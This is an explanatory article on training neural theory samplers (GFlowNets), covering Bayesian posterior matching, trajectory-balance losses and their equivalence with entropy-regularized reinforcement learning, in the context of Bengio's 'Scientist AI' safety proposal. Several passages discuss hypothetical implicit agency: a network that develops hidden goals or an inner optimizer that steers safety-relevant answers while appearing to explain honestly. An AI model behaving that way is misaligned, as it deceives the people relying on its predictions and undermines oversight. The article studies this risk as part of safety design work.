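# Distribution-matching and reward-maximizing training of neural theory samplers

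## What is a neural theory sampler, and why might it become an agent?

A neural theory sampler is a neural network that proposes explanations of a dataset. It builds each explanation piece by piece, making a random choice at each step, so two runs on the same data may produce different theories. A theory can take any form that can be written down exactly, such as an equation, a diagram of which genes switch others on or off, or a list of statements about causes and effects. These networks interest people who want to automate parts of science, as well as a group of AI safety researchers around Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The safety researchers hope that a machine built to explain the world would be safer than one built to act in it.

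There are two ways to train a theory sampler. Reward maximization raises the expected score of the network's outputs, so in the limit the network outputs only the best theory. Distribution matching aims for a network that outputs each theory as often as the evidence warrants, including poor theories occasionally. Bengio's group favours distribution matching.

### Bayes' rule over theories

"As often as the evidence warrants" has an exact meaning, which comes from Bayes' rule. Write T for a theory and D for the data. Then

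P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

The prior, P(T), is the probability of the theory before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood, P(D | T), is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. Their product is the theory's score. P(D), also known as the partition function or Z, is the sum of the scores of all theories. Dividing each score by P(D) gives the posterior over theories, which sums to one.

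*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior that favours theories with short descriptions. Theories are written in a fixed language, and each extra bit of description halves the prior, so a theory that takes ten more bits to describe has a prior 2^10, or 1,024, times smaller. This is a quantitative form of Occam's razor, and the numbers depend on the language. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose the language is an open question.

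Suppose there are only three candidate theories. Theory A takes 20 bits to write down, B and C take 21 each, and the data are three times as likely under either A or B as under C.

| Theory | Length | Relative prior | Relative likelihood | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bits | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 21 bits | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 21 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A and B fit the data equally well, and A is ahead only because it is one bit shorter.

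B and C are worth keeping because they may disagree with A about something important. If B implies that a new drug will damage the liver, while A and C imply that it won't, then averaging over the posterior gives a 30 percent chance of damage. Using A alone gives zero. Tristan Deleu's thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes both procedures and cautions that averaging assumes one of the candidate theories is true. In practice, averaging tends to predict worse than ordinary ensembles of models, perhaps because the true theory is often not among the candidates.

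The sum is easy to compute for three theories, but nobody can compute it for realistic sets of theories. A directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows between variables that never form a loop, is a simple kind of theory. Three variables allow 25 such graphs, five allow about 29,200, a figure from *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026), and ten allow about 4.2 × 10^18. A computer that scored a million graphs a second would need more than 130,000 years for the ten-variable case. Theories in ordinary or mathematical language are even harder to sum over because they have no maximum length.

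Comparing two theories is still easy because Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, so A is twice as probable as B however many other theories there are. Calculating a theory's actual probability, such as the 0.6, is hard because it requires Z.

### Learning to infer once

Statisticians have avoided computing Z for decades. The classic method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from some theory and repeatedly makes small random changes, favouring those that raise the score. In the long run, this random walk visits theories in proportion to their posterior probability. But when the good theories lie far apart with poor ones in between, the walk may need exponential time to cross from one cluster to another, as *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) points out. The walk also has to be run again for each new dataset.

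Amortized inference does most of its computation in advance. A network trains on many cases, which takes considerable computation, and then maps each new case directly to an approximate answer. According to *Posterior SBC* (2025), this mapping typically takes well under a second. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) trains a single network to handle varying priors, likelihoods and numbers of unknowns, whereas earlier networks mostly served one model or a narrow family. It gave competitive approximations with far less computation than a standard Monte Carlo method. However, its answers are bell curves over numerical unknowns, a much easier kind of posterior than one over theories.

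Besides being fast, a neural sampler may be able to use patterns in the candidates already found. Jain and colleagues describe a search through a space of candidates that has found three peaks of probability, which seem to lie on a grid. A network that has learned this pattern may guess where the fourth peak is, while a random walk doesn't use the pattern and can only find the peak by chance. Training finds the rule the network uses to guess, without anyone writing it down, and stores it somewhere in the network's parameters.

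A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, performs amortized inference over objects that can be built in steps. The user supplies a positive reward for every finished object, and training aims to make the network sample each object with probability proportional to its reward, using losses that penalize departures from that proportion. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the GFlowNet learns to sample the posterior, as Bengio explains in the workshop talk *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) built a theory sampler of this kind in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*. It constructs a graph one arrow at a time and cannot produce a graph with a loop. On graphs small enough for a computer to calculate the true posterior, the sampler learned an accurate approximation of it.

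According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), current AI-scientist systems typically rate competing hypotheses by task-specific heuristics or experimental scores instead of maintaining probabilities over them.

### The Scientist AI proposal

The most ambitious proposed use of theory samplers is the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues. Its world model generates causal theories that explain the observations, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. Its inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. Bengio and colleagues name GFlowNets as one way to train these networks, and they want the inference machine to learn from synthetic examples generated from the world model's theories.

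They make this split because describing how a world works can be far simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. Similarly, the equations of physics are short, but predicting a molecule's properties from them takes a lot of computation. The theories can therefore stay compact even when the networks around them must be large.

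This is the long-term plan. In the short term, the authors suggest fine-tuning an existing frontier model to serve as a guardrail, which estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm. They also admit that GFlowNet-style methods have so far handled only theories that cover narrow domains and are short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate.

The design is meant to deliver intelligence without agency, and for that the authors need an account of what agency is. They break it into three pillars, each a matter of degree:

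- *Affordances* are the room that a system has to act and so to change things. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and still has none.
- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome in the environment over another, where nothing beforehand favoured either. A chess program has it, since it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained in the ordinary way to give accurate probabilities lacks it, but acquires a little if its designer counts one class double.
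- *Intelligence* covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues think a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers that concern them, so removing one would be enough to deal with most of the risk of losing control. They propose eliminating goal-directedness and, as a second line of defence, reducing affordances.

The sampler has to remain intelligent. According to the argument about affordances, the network has nothing to choose because each question has one correct probability. This is exactly true only at the optimum of training, which the authors grant finite computing power won't reach, so the argument is weaker than it first looks. They also note that a machine that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who act on its answers.

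Errors in a theory sampler are also hard to detect. A correct sampler should output theory B 30% of the time, so a single draw of B doesn't reveal an error. If the network's probability of outputting B drifted from 0.30 to 0.35, it would take a few hundred draws to notice, and the person checking would already have to know that 0.30 was correct. When the space of theories is large, nobody can compute the correct probability.

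How agentic a theory sampler is therefore depends mostly on how goal-directed it is. Here, a sampler is goal-directed to the degree that the network outputs a theory because of what will happen once people have it.

### A readable theory from an unreadable network

A causal graph on five variables has at most ten arrows. Anyone can read it, and the format allows nothing but a graph, so it is very hard to see how it could scheme. This reasoning doesn't apply to the network that picked the arrows, because it may have millions of parameters and no one has specified what it computes between receiving the data and adding the first arrow.

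The larger proposal has the same gap. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be interpretable, because the prior favors compact ones with few causes per effect. But they write that the networks' weights and activations are not interpretable by default, and that the inference machine's intuitive answers will generally stay opaque, although a user could ask for more and more detailed explanations.

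The description-length prior makes a theory with ten bits of hidden instructions 1,024 times less probable than the same theory without them, but it doesn't penalize extra bits in the network itself. The paper separately argues that a network short of computing power has none to spare for plotting, since any effort spent on a long-term plan would make its predictions worse elsewhere. That pressure is plausible, but there is no comparable figure for its strength.

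Training a network to propose theories might produce something like an agent in at least one way. Nearly all possible theories are hopeless, so the network has to find the tiny fraction worth proposing, and some form of internal search may be an efficient way to do it. If the data are about the human world, the network also has to represent people, laboratories and what they do with new findings. Doing all this takes considerable intelligence, and the network could affect the world through the people who read its output. To be an agent, it would then need only a preference about outcomes, which training might instill unintentionally. This route to agency is conjectural. Today's samplers, which mostly propose small graphs, are poor candidates for it, but a sampler on the scale of a frontier model would be a much better one.

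*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 proposal, calls this worry implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. In the newer design, the theory sampler has a smaller role as an "Explainer" that suggests statements relevant to a question. The main network, the "Predictor", estimates how probable those statements are and averages over them. The paper's main defence is consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on what happens in the world after people use the outputs. The paper still lists an inner optimizer as a concern. This would be a search process inside the Predictor's weights, with its own objective, that could produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that bear on safety.

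### Selecting theories and selecting networks

Talk of "selection pressure" in this area can mean either of two things, and it's easy to slide between them.

Selection among theories is anything other than posterior probability that makes some theories appear more often than others. For example, if theory A has a posterior probability of 60% but makes up 80% of the samples, there is selection for A. The cause may be a fault in training or a user who discards some samples of a rival theory.

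Selection among networks is any feature of training that favours some parameter settings over others. All training involves selection, so the property it selects for is what matters. The 2026 paper allows training to favour one candidate Predictor over another for fitting the data, but never for the consequences of deploying it.

Selection among theories and selection among networks can occur separately. A one-line program that always prints "A" selects among theories as strongly as possible, but it has no agency. Suppose instead that two networks both give the correct probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and are also correct on every other dataset in their training. One uses a learned scoring rule, while the other runs an internal search whose objective has matched the posterior on every dataset so far. Neither network's outputs show selection among theories. The difference is in which network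 training produced, and it may not be visible until the networks receive an unfamiliar dataset. The two kinds of selection can also affect each other. If people keep the theories they like and train the next network on them, their choice among theories also becomes a choice among networks.

We can train two copies of the same untrained network on the same theories and scores, one to match and the other to maximize. If training succeeds, the first outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an expected score of 4.6, and the second outputs A every time, for a score of 6. The second network has dropped the warning about the liver, which is the sort of overconfidence that Bengio and colleagues want matching to prevent. But this overconfidence doesn't make it an agent. For both networks, the score is a fixed function of a theory and a dataset, and nothing that happens in the world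 after the output can raise it. The example leaves open whether it matters for agency that a network learned to match or to maximize.

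## How does matching a posterior differ from finding its maximum?

Reward maximization can ignore the partition function, the sum of all theories' scores, because it doesn't affect which theory scores highest. Distribution matching has to generate a theory with 60% of the posterior probability in 60% of samples, using scores computed one theory at a time. GFlowNets do this by tracking how probability divides at each step in building a theory.

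### Building a theory one piece at a time

An online tutorial by Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) explains the procedure with Lego boats. A builder starts with nothing, adds one block at a time and then stops. Only the finished object earns a reward, which is higher the more the object looks like a boat. The goal of training is a builder that can produce all the boat-like objects, and better boats more often, rather than only the single most boat-like one.

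A theory sampler builds a theory piece by piece, starting from the empty theory, and each partly built theory is a state. The forward policy, P_F, is the network's probability distribution over the next move, which is either to add a particular piece or to stop. The finished theory x receives a reward R(x), here its score, which must be positive. No move removes a piece, so construction never returns to an earlier state. The sequence of states from the empty theory to the finished one is a path, and its probability, P_F(path), is the product of the probabilities of its moves.

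Suppose theories A, B and C are made of two possible causal claims, p and q. A is p alone, C is q alone, and B contains both, so the drug damages the liver only if both claims hold. The network first picks one claim, then either stops or adds the other. There is one way to build A and one way to build C, but two ways to build B.

The same theory can usually be built by several routes. A graph with ten arrows can be built in 10!, or 3,628,800, orders, and a method that doesn't account for them gets the probabilities wrong. For example, the network might choose each move in proportion to the total score of the theories it can still reach. After p it can reach A and B, with a total of 9, and after q it can reach B and C, with a total of 4. It would then pick p with probability 9/13, and it would produce A, B and C with probabilities 6/13, 6/13 and 1/13. B would be as common as A, although its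 score is half as large, because both routes count its full score.

Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, prove the general result that this procedure samples each object in proportion to its reward times the number of ways to build it. In their work on molecules, the error makes large ones exponentially too common. With theories, it would work against Occam's razor. A ten-arrow graph can be built in 3.6 million orders, which would cancel almost 22 bits of the penalty on its description length.

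### Flow and the backward policy

Their remedy is to treat construction as water running through pipes. In the example, 10 litres enter at the empty theory and divide at every choice, and 6 litres must drain out at A, 3 at B and 1 at C. The flow through a state is roughly the total reward reachable from it. It can be less when a theory has several routes, because each route carries only part of that theory's reward. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) gives a small network in which the rewards reachable from one state add up to 6, but only 4 units flow through that state. The other 2 arrive by a route that bypasses it.

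The backward policy, P_B, determines how the reward is divided among the routes. Given a theory, it gives the probability of each possible last move. If P_B gives equal probability to p and q as the last claim added to B, then each route carries 1.5 of B's 3 litres. The state containing only p carries 7.5 litres, 6 for A and 1.5 for B, and the state containing only q carries 2.5.

The forward policy follows by division. The network picks p first with probability 7.5/10, or 0.75. From there it stops with probability 6/7.5, or 0.8, so it outputs A with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. It outputs C with probability 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. It can reach B by two routes, with total probability 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3.

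The split between the routes doesn't have to be equal. If all of B's water went through p, the network would pick p first 90% of the time instead of 75%, but the output probabilities would still be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *GFlowNet Foundations* suggests that a designer might favour shorter routes or let the network learn whichever backward policy makes the rest of training easier.

*Trajectory balance* (Malkin and colleagues, 2022) compared fixed and learned backward policies, P_B, on a grid where each move goes one cell along some axis. On a 64 × 64 grid, networks that learned P_B converged much faster than networks with a fixed equal split. They also tended to make all their moves along one axis before starting on the other, perhaps because that habit is simpler for a network to represent accurately. Ease of learning thus selected among networks, but harmlessly, because matching the scores determines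 only how often each object should come out and leaves many ways of constructing it equally good.

### Three conditions for a correct sampler

Nobody can set the flows by hand in a realistic space of theories, so a neural network has to learn them. Researchers have proposed several conditions that hold everywhere only when the sampler is correct, and squaring the violations of any one of them gives a training loss.

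The flow-matching condition came first, in the 2021 paper on molecules. At every state between the start and the finished theories, the flow in equals the flow out:

sum of F(s → s′) over all s that lead to s′ = sum of F(s′ → s″) over all s″ that s′ leads to

In the example, 7.5 litres enter the state containing p, 6 leave for A, and 1.5 leave for B. Checking the condition requires listing every state that could have come just before, which is slow when there are many.

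*GFlowNet Foundations* introduced the detailed-balance condition, which concerns one move at a time and needs no such list:

F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′)

For the move from p to B, the left side is 7.5 × 0.2 and the right side is 3 × 0.5, both 1.5.

Both conditions compare neighbouring states, so information travels slowly. When the network comes across a surprisingly good theory at the end of a long path, the first update corrects only the last step, and the correction has to work its way back over later visits. The trajectory-balance condition covers a whole path at once:

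Z × P_F(path) = R(x) × P_B(path | x)

For the path through p to B, this gives 10 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 3 × 0.5. The network no longer has to estimate the flow at intermediate states, though it does need an estimate of Z, which is a single number learned along with the policies. The loss is

L(path) = (log Z + log P_F(path) − log R(x) − log P_B(path | x))²

The quantity inside the brackets, the log residual, is positive when the sampler takes the path too often and negative when it takes the path too rarely. Since it measures a ratio, a path sampled at twice its proper probability has a loss of about 0.48, whether it ends at the most probable theory or at one with a posterior probability of one in a billion.

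To train the sampler, a program draws a path from the current network, or from a more random version of it, and scores the theory at the end. It then adjusts the parameters and the estimate of Z to shrink the loss, and repeats. It doesn't need a collection of correct theories to imitate. According to the tutorial, this removes much of the usual worry about overfitting and makes underfitting the danger instead, because the program can score as many new theories as computing time allows.

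Whitammer and colleagues found that trajectory balance usually learned faster than the two older losses. On a molecule task with about 10^16 possible objects, it ran up to five times faster than flow matching, mainly because it didn't have to list earlier states. Its sampling probabilities also tracked the rewards more closely on held-out molecules. However, its loss depends on a whole random path, so its gradients can be noisier.

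### Why zero loss gives the posterior

If the loss is zero on every path, then Z × P_F(path) = R(x) × P_B(path | x) on every path. Take one theory x and add up both sides over all the paths that end at it. On the left, the path probabilities add up to P(x), the probability that the sampler outputs x. On the right, they add up to 1, because once x is given, some path must have led to it. So

Z × P(x) = R(x)

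The probabilities P(x) sum to 1 over all theories, so Z equals the sum of the scores, and P(x) = R(x)/Z. With theory scores as the reward, this is Bayes' rule. Whitammer and colleagues prove the result this way.

The estimate of the partition function Z starts as a guess, and the loss can be zero on all four paths of the example only if the estimate is 10. Training the sampler perfectly therefore also yields Z, without computing it directly.

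The guarantee requires zero loss on every path, including those the sampler never takes. For example, a sampler that always outputs A and estimates Z as 6 has zero loss on its only path, since 6 × 1 = 6. Training must therefore cover the other paths too, and the network must be flexible enough to represent the solution.

### One faulty sampler, two ways to train it

Reward maximization has a different optimum, always A, because moving any probability from B or C to A raises the expected score.

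Training to match the posterior and training to maximize reward could move the same starting network in opposite directions. Suppose a sampler outputs theory A 98% of the time and theories B and C 1% of the time each, and correctly estimates Z as 10. If the two routes to B are equally likely under both the forward and backward policies, the factors of 1/2 cancel in the loss, leaving one residual per theory.

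| Theory | Posterior | Sampler | Log residual | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 | 11.57 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 5.30 |

For B, the residual is log(10 × 0.01 / 3). The push on a path's log probability is proportional to the residual, so a visit to B pushes B's log probability up about seven times as hard as a visit to A pushes A's down. Visits to B are rare at first (one in a hundred if the sampler trains on its own output), but the average update still lowers the probability of A and raises the probabilities of B and C.

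The average update under reward maximization has the opposite effect on all three. The sampler's expected score is already 5.92. A scores slightly more than that, so its probability rises, while B and C score less, so their already small probabilities fall. B's probability falls despite its score of 3 only because the sampler's average is higher. Under matching, the same score gives B 30% of the samples, and the expected score falls from 5.92 to 4.6 as the sampler reaches the target distribution.

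Training on the sampler's own output also distorts the estimate of Z. Whitammer and colleagues observe that, under simple gradient updates, log Z follows a moving average over the paths visited in training. If the faulty sampler stayed fixed while Z adjusted, the estimate would drop from 10 to about 6.5, because the sampler nearly always visits A. A's residual would shrink to 0.07, making the sampler look almost right on the theory it visits most, while B's would widen to −3.83.

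Finding the best theory requires only a ranking, while matching the posterior also requires the ratios between scores. Scores of 6, 3 and 1 give the same best theory as scores of 6, 5.9 and 5.8, but a different posterior. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand doesn't change the posterior, since Z absorbs the factor, but in the first case an error that doubles B's score from 3 to 6 raises its share from 30% to 46%. Someone who trusts the ranking but not the size of the gaps has less reason to prefer matching.

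Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues originally wanted matching because it gives varied samples. In drug discovery, a laboratory may test a large batch of molecules at once, choosing them with a fast model that predicts how well each will work. Because those predictions can be wrong, it is risky to fill the batch with near copies of the top-ranked molecule. They compared a GFlowNet with PPO, a standard reward-maximizing algorithm, on molecules meant to bind to a particular protein. Among the 1,000 best molecules from each method, the average similarity between pairs was 0.44 for the GFlowNet and 0.62 for PPO, and PPO's best results levelled off during training.

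A sampler can produce varied candidates without making them worse. Whitammer and colleagues drew 2,048 peptides, or short protein sequences, from each of several trained samplers and kept the top 100 by predicted antimicrobial activity. The GFlowNet's peptides averaged 0.85, against 0.80 and 0.79 for two reinforcement learning methods, and typically differed from one another by about 18 edits, compared with 7 or 8 for the other two methods. The lead in activity is modest and comes from three training runs. The GFlowNet's reward was also the cube of the predicted activity, so it wasn't matching the original score. Still, the result suggests that a method trained to find the maximum can produce worse candidates than one that spreads out, because it may settle on the first good region it finds.

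### What happens when theories tie

Suppose new data raise B's score to 6, level with A. Matching now requires A and B to be sampled with probability 6/13 (46%) each, and C with probability 1/13. Reward maximization rules out C but does not determine how to divide the samples between A and B, because sampling only A, only B or any mixture of the two gives an expected score of 6. The division the network learns depends on incidental factors such as its initial parameters and the random draws during training.

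This matters because tied theories can disagree. A maximizing sampler could put the chance of liver damage anywhere from zero to 100% and satisfy its objective equally well, whereas a matching sampler has to put it at 46%. Exact ties are also common in causal inference. Without further assumptions, a correlation between two variables fits a causal arrow in either direction equally well. In *Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu warns that picking one such model arbitrarily could lead to unsafe decisions, and gives this as a reason for keeping the whole posterior.

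Near ties also make maximization sensitive to small changes in score. If A scores 6 and B scores 5.99, the optimal reward-maximizing sampler always outputs A, but raising B's score to 6.01 makes it always output B. Under distribution matching, the same change raises B's probability only from 46.1% to 46.2%.

Ties now matter in practice for training language models to reason, because a program often checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem and gives every correct solution the same reward, however the model reached it. The usual training methods maximize that reward. *FlowRL* (2025) instead uses trajectory balance and a learned partition function for each problem, to preserve several kinds of good solution. *GFlowRL* (2026) describes the same contrast, and its target is a softmax of the reward, which turns any set of rewards into positive probabilities. A language model builds text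 in only one order, left to right, so P_B equals 1 and drops out of the loss. In that special case, matching is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a suitable bonus for randomness.

### Sliding from matching to maximizing

The contrast between the two optima isn't all or nothing. A designer can raise the reward to a power β before training, so that the target becomes

P(x) proportional to R(x)^β

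*Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* (2023) calls β the inverse temperature, a term from physics. At β = 0 all theories are equally likely, and at β = 1 the target is the posterior. Raising β above 1 shifts more of the probability to the most probable theory.

| β | A | B | C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | 5.30 |
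| 4 | 0.940 | 0.059 | 0.001 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.004 | under 0.001 | 5.99 |

Every row uses the same training procedure. The loss is trajectory balance, and a perfect sampler has zero loss on every path. Only the target differs, so we can't tell from the label "GFlowNet" alone how close a sampler is to a maximizer.

In practice, β is often well above 1. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues used 4 in one of their molecule experiments and confirmed that this shifted the samples toward higher rewards. Whitammer and colleagues tried values from 4 to 16 on molecules and used 3 for peptides. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) explains why a larger β is useful. The task was to order the operations in a computation so that it runs faster, and when the reward was simply the speedup, finding a fast schedule took too many samples to be practical. Raising β sharpens the target distribution, which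 makes the schedules better on average but less varied.

A fast schedule has no correct probability, so the designer can choose whatever β is useful. A theory does have a correct probability, its posterior, and raising β above 1 distorts it. Raising the likelihood to the fourth power is like counting every observation four times, and raising the prior to the fourth power also exaggerates the preference for short theories. At β = 4, the chance of liver damage in the example falls from 30% to 6% without any new data.

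One network can also learn a range of targets by taking β as an additional input. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* gives the network the logarithm of the temperature, because the policy changes fastest when the temperature is close to zero. *Learning to Scale Logits* found that training one network with β fed in the usual way was numerically harder than training a separate sampler for each value of β.

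Increasing β never breaks ties. If theories A and B both score 6, a larger β moves the probability of C toward zero, and the probabilities of A and B each approach one half.

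## Is distribution matching a kind of reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing moves, to increase its total reward. In the ordinary version, an optimal policy need not be random, which is why a theory sampler trained this way ends up always producing theory A. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning also rewards the policy for randomness, so its optimal policy is random. Matching a posterior is entropy-regularized reinforcement learning with a particular choice of rewards.

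Whether distribution matching is a kind of reinforcement learning matters because many worries about AI agents concern systems trained to seek reward. If matching is a way of seeking reward, then training a sampler to match a distribution rather than maximize reward is not enough to show that it is safe.

### Reward plus randomness

Write p for the posterior over theories and q for the sampler's output distribution. A standard measure of the mismatch between them is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

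KL(q, p) = sum over x of q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x))

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Putting R(x)/Z in place of p(x) and separating the logarithms gives

KL(q, p) = log Z − (E_q[log R] + H(q))

where E_q[log R] is the average log score of the sampler's output and H(q) is the output's entropy. Since log Z is the same for every sampler, minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing average log score plus entropy. The most that any sampler can attain is log Z, and only the posterior attains it.

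With scores of 6, 3 and 1, the ceiling is log 10, or 2.30.

| Sampler | Average log score | Entropy | Total | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior (60%, 30%, 10%) | 1.40 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Uniform (a third each) | 0.96 | 1.10 | 2.06 | 0.24 |
| Nearly always A (98%, 1%, 1%) | 1.77 | 0.11 | 1.88 | 0.42 |
| Always A | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 | 0.51 |

A sampler that always chooses A gets the highest average log score, log 6, but nothing for randomness. By this measure, it is further from the posterior than one that picks uniformly regardless of the data.

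The reward has to be the logarithm of the score. If it were the score itself, the same entropy bonus would make each theory's probability proportional to e raised to its score, and A would get about 95% of the samples.

*SkillFlow* (2026) includes a proof that matching R^β is the same as maximizing expected log reward plus 1/β times the entropy. Raising β from 1 to 4, which gives A 94% of the samples, therefore cuts the weight on entropy to a quarter. As that weight approaches zero, the objective becomes ordinary reward maximization.

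### Why the equivalence seemed to hold only on trees

The identity above treats a sampler as picking a whole theory in one step. Samplers actually build a theory one piece at a time, and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds an entropy bonus at every step. The policy is therefore rewarded for varying the steps it takes, even when they produce the same theory.

The sampler can reach theory B through p or through q. Splitting evenly between these routes earns it an extra log 2, or 0.69, each time it produces B. The optimal policy makes each path's probability proportional to the score at its end, so B's score counts twice. The path weights add up to 13, so A, B and C get probabilities of 6/13, 6/13 and 1/13, the same biased shares as under the rule that ignored multiple routes. Under these rewards, a sampler with the correct posterior probabilities can earn at most 2.51, while the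 biased one earns log 13, or 2.56, so training would favour the biased one.

Bengio and colleagues concluded from this bias in *GFlowNet Foundations* that entropy-regularized reinforcement learning and GFlowNets find the same result only when the construction graph is a tree, meaning every object has exactly one route. They presented the bias on other graphs as a strong reason to use GFlowNets instead.

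One way around the restriction is to record in each state how the builder got there, which turns any construction graph into a tree, as *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* (2023) points out. In the example, "B through p" and "B through q" become separate endpoints. Both would still carry B's full score of 3, so the bias remains unless someone divides the score between them.

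### The missing reward

The general solution uses the backward policy, P_B, to divide the score in just this way. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, rejected the claim about trees and proved an equivalence for any construction graph without loops. Their policy earns a reward at every step:

reward for moving from s to s′ = log P_B(s | s′)

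reward for finishing theory x = log R(x)

With a fixed backward policy, no discounting of later rewards and an entropy weight of 1, the optimal policy is the GFlowNet's forward policy.

In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, when each move has only one possible result, the optimal policy takes each path with probability proportional to e raised to the path's total reward. Here, e raised to the total reward equals R(x) × P_B(path | x). Summing this over all paths to a theory x gives R(x), as in the proof for trajectory balance, so the sampler outputs x with probability R(x)/Z.

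In the example, each route to B now includes a step reward of log 0.5, or −0.69, which cancels the bonus for varying the route. The path weights become 6, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 10, and the shares return to 60%, 30% and 10%. For a causal graph with an equal split among routes, the step reward for adding the kth arrow is −log k. The rewards for ten arrows sum to −15.1, which is minus the logarithm of 3.6 million, the number of orders in which the arrows could be added.

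Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, generalized the theorem, showing that only the total correction along a path matters. A designer can therefore split the correction among the steps in any way, and can also reward partly built objects. They note that the correction is unnecessary when every object has the same number of paths leading to it, because Z absorbs the shared factor. Theories of different lengths rarely meet that condition.

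Tiapkin and colleagues warn that changing the entropy weight without rescaling the step rewards biases the policy. Suppose a designer halves the entropy weight to sample theories in proportion to their squared scores. Theory B should then get 9/46 of the samples, or about 20%. If the step rewards aren't rescaled, B's two paths have weights of only 2.25 each, and B gets 11%. The policy is now biased against theories with many paths.

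This affects how we should interpret the early comparison in which PPO produced less varied molecules than a GFlowNet did. According to Tiapkin and colleagues, that experiment used too small an entropy weight for PPO and gave no step rewards. The two methods had different targets, so the result is evidence about those targets and is only weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning can sample in proportion to reward.

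Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) later gave PPO the step rewards and the full entropy term in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*. They report that the corrected algorithm outperformed trajectory balance and two other GFlowNet losses on tasks ranging from artificial test distributions to molecular graphs. They also tested PPO with the correct step rewards but without a penalty that the derivation requires for reusing old samples. That version performed worse the more updates it made from each batch.

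### Which loss corresponds to which algorithm

The equivalence pairs each quantity in one field with a quantity in the other. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, which here include the entropy bonuses.

| GFlowNet | Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Forward policy | Policy |
| Log backward probability | Reward for a construction step |
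| Log score of a finished theory | Final reward |
| Log flow through a state | Optimal value of that state |
| Log Z | Optimal value of the empty theory |

Several losses also coincide. One of the algorithms involved, path consistency learning, checks that the values at the two ends of a path differ by the amount that the rewards and the policy's probabilities imply. For a complete path, its error is

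−V(start) + total reward − log P_F(path)

where V(start) is the network's estimate of the value of the empty theory. With log Z as that value and the corrected rewards, the error becomes −log Z + log R(x) + log P_B(path | x) − log P_F(path). This is the trajectory-balance residual with its sign reversed, and squaring removes the sign.

| GFlowNet loss | Reinforcement learning algorithm |
|---|---|
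| Trajectory balance, on whole paths | Path consistency learning |
| Subtrajectory balance, on parts of paths | Path consistency learning |
| Detailed balance, on single moves | Soft Q-learning, which learns a value for each move |
| Modified detailed balance, when every state is a finished object | Soft Q-learning with the policy as the learned quantity |

Deleu and colleagues prove that these pairings hold up to a constant factor that depends on the entropy weight. The original flow-matching loss is more loosely related to reinforcement learning. *GFlowNet Foundations* cites temporal-difference learning as the inspiration for this loss. That method updates each state's value using the value of the next state.

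The last row of the table, modified detailed balance, is a loss for training a theory sampler. Deleu, Góis and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for sampling causal graphs, where every partly built graph is also a complete theory. In the equivalent reinforcement learning problem, the reward for adding an arrow is the change in the graph's log score plus the log backward probability. Their network was therefore trained by a form of soft Q-learning, though no one had yet shown the connection.

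Experiments support the algebra. Deleu and colleagues trained samplers on causal graphs with five variables, few enough to calculate the true posterior, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. Trajectory balance and path consistency learning performed very similarly, as did modified detailed balance and its reinforcement learning counterpart. Soft Actor-Critic, a popular algorithm for continuous control, did worse on average, mainly because its training was unstable.

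On a larger task, building evolutionary trees from biological sequences, the paired methods gave similar but not identical results on most datasets. On one dataset, the correlation between a tree's log probability and its score was 0.91 for detailed balance and 0.87 for soft Q-learning. The two methods used different network designs, which may explain some of the gap.

Reinforcement learning methods can also train these samplers as well as the balance objectives do. On a task with about 10^16 possible molecules, Tiapkin and colleagues found that a variant of soft Q-learning tracked the rewards more closely than trajectory balance or detailed balance, and about as closely as subtrajectory balance. It also found more distinct high-reward molecules than any of the three.

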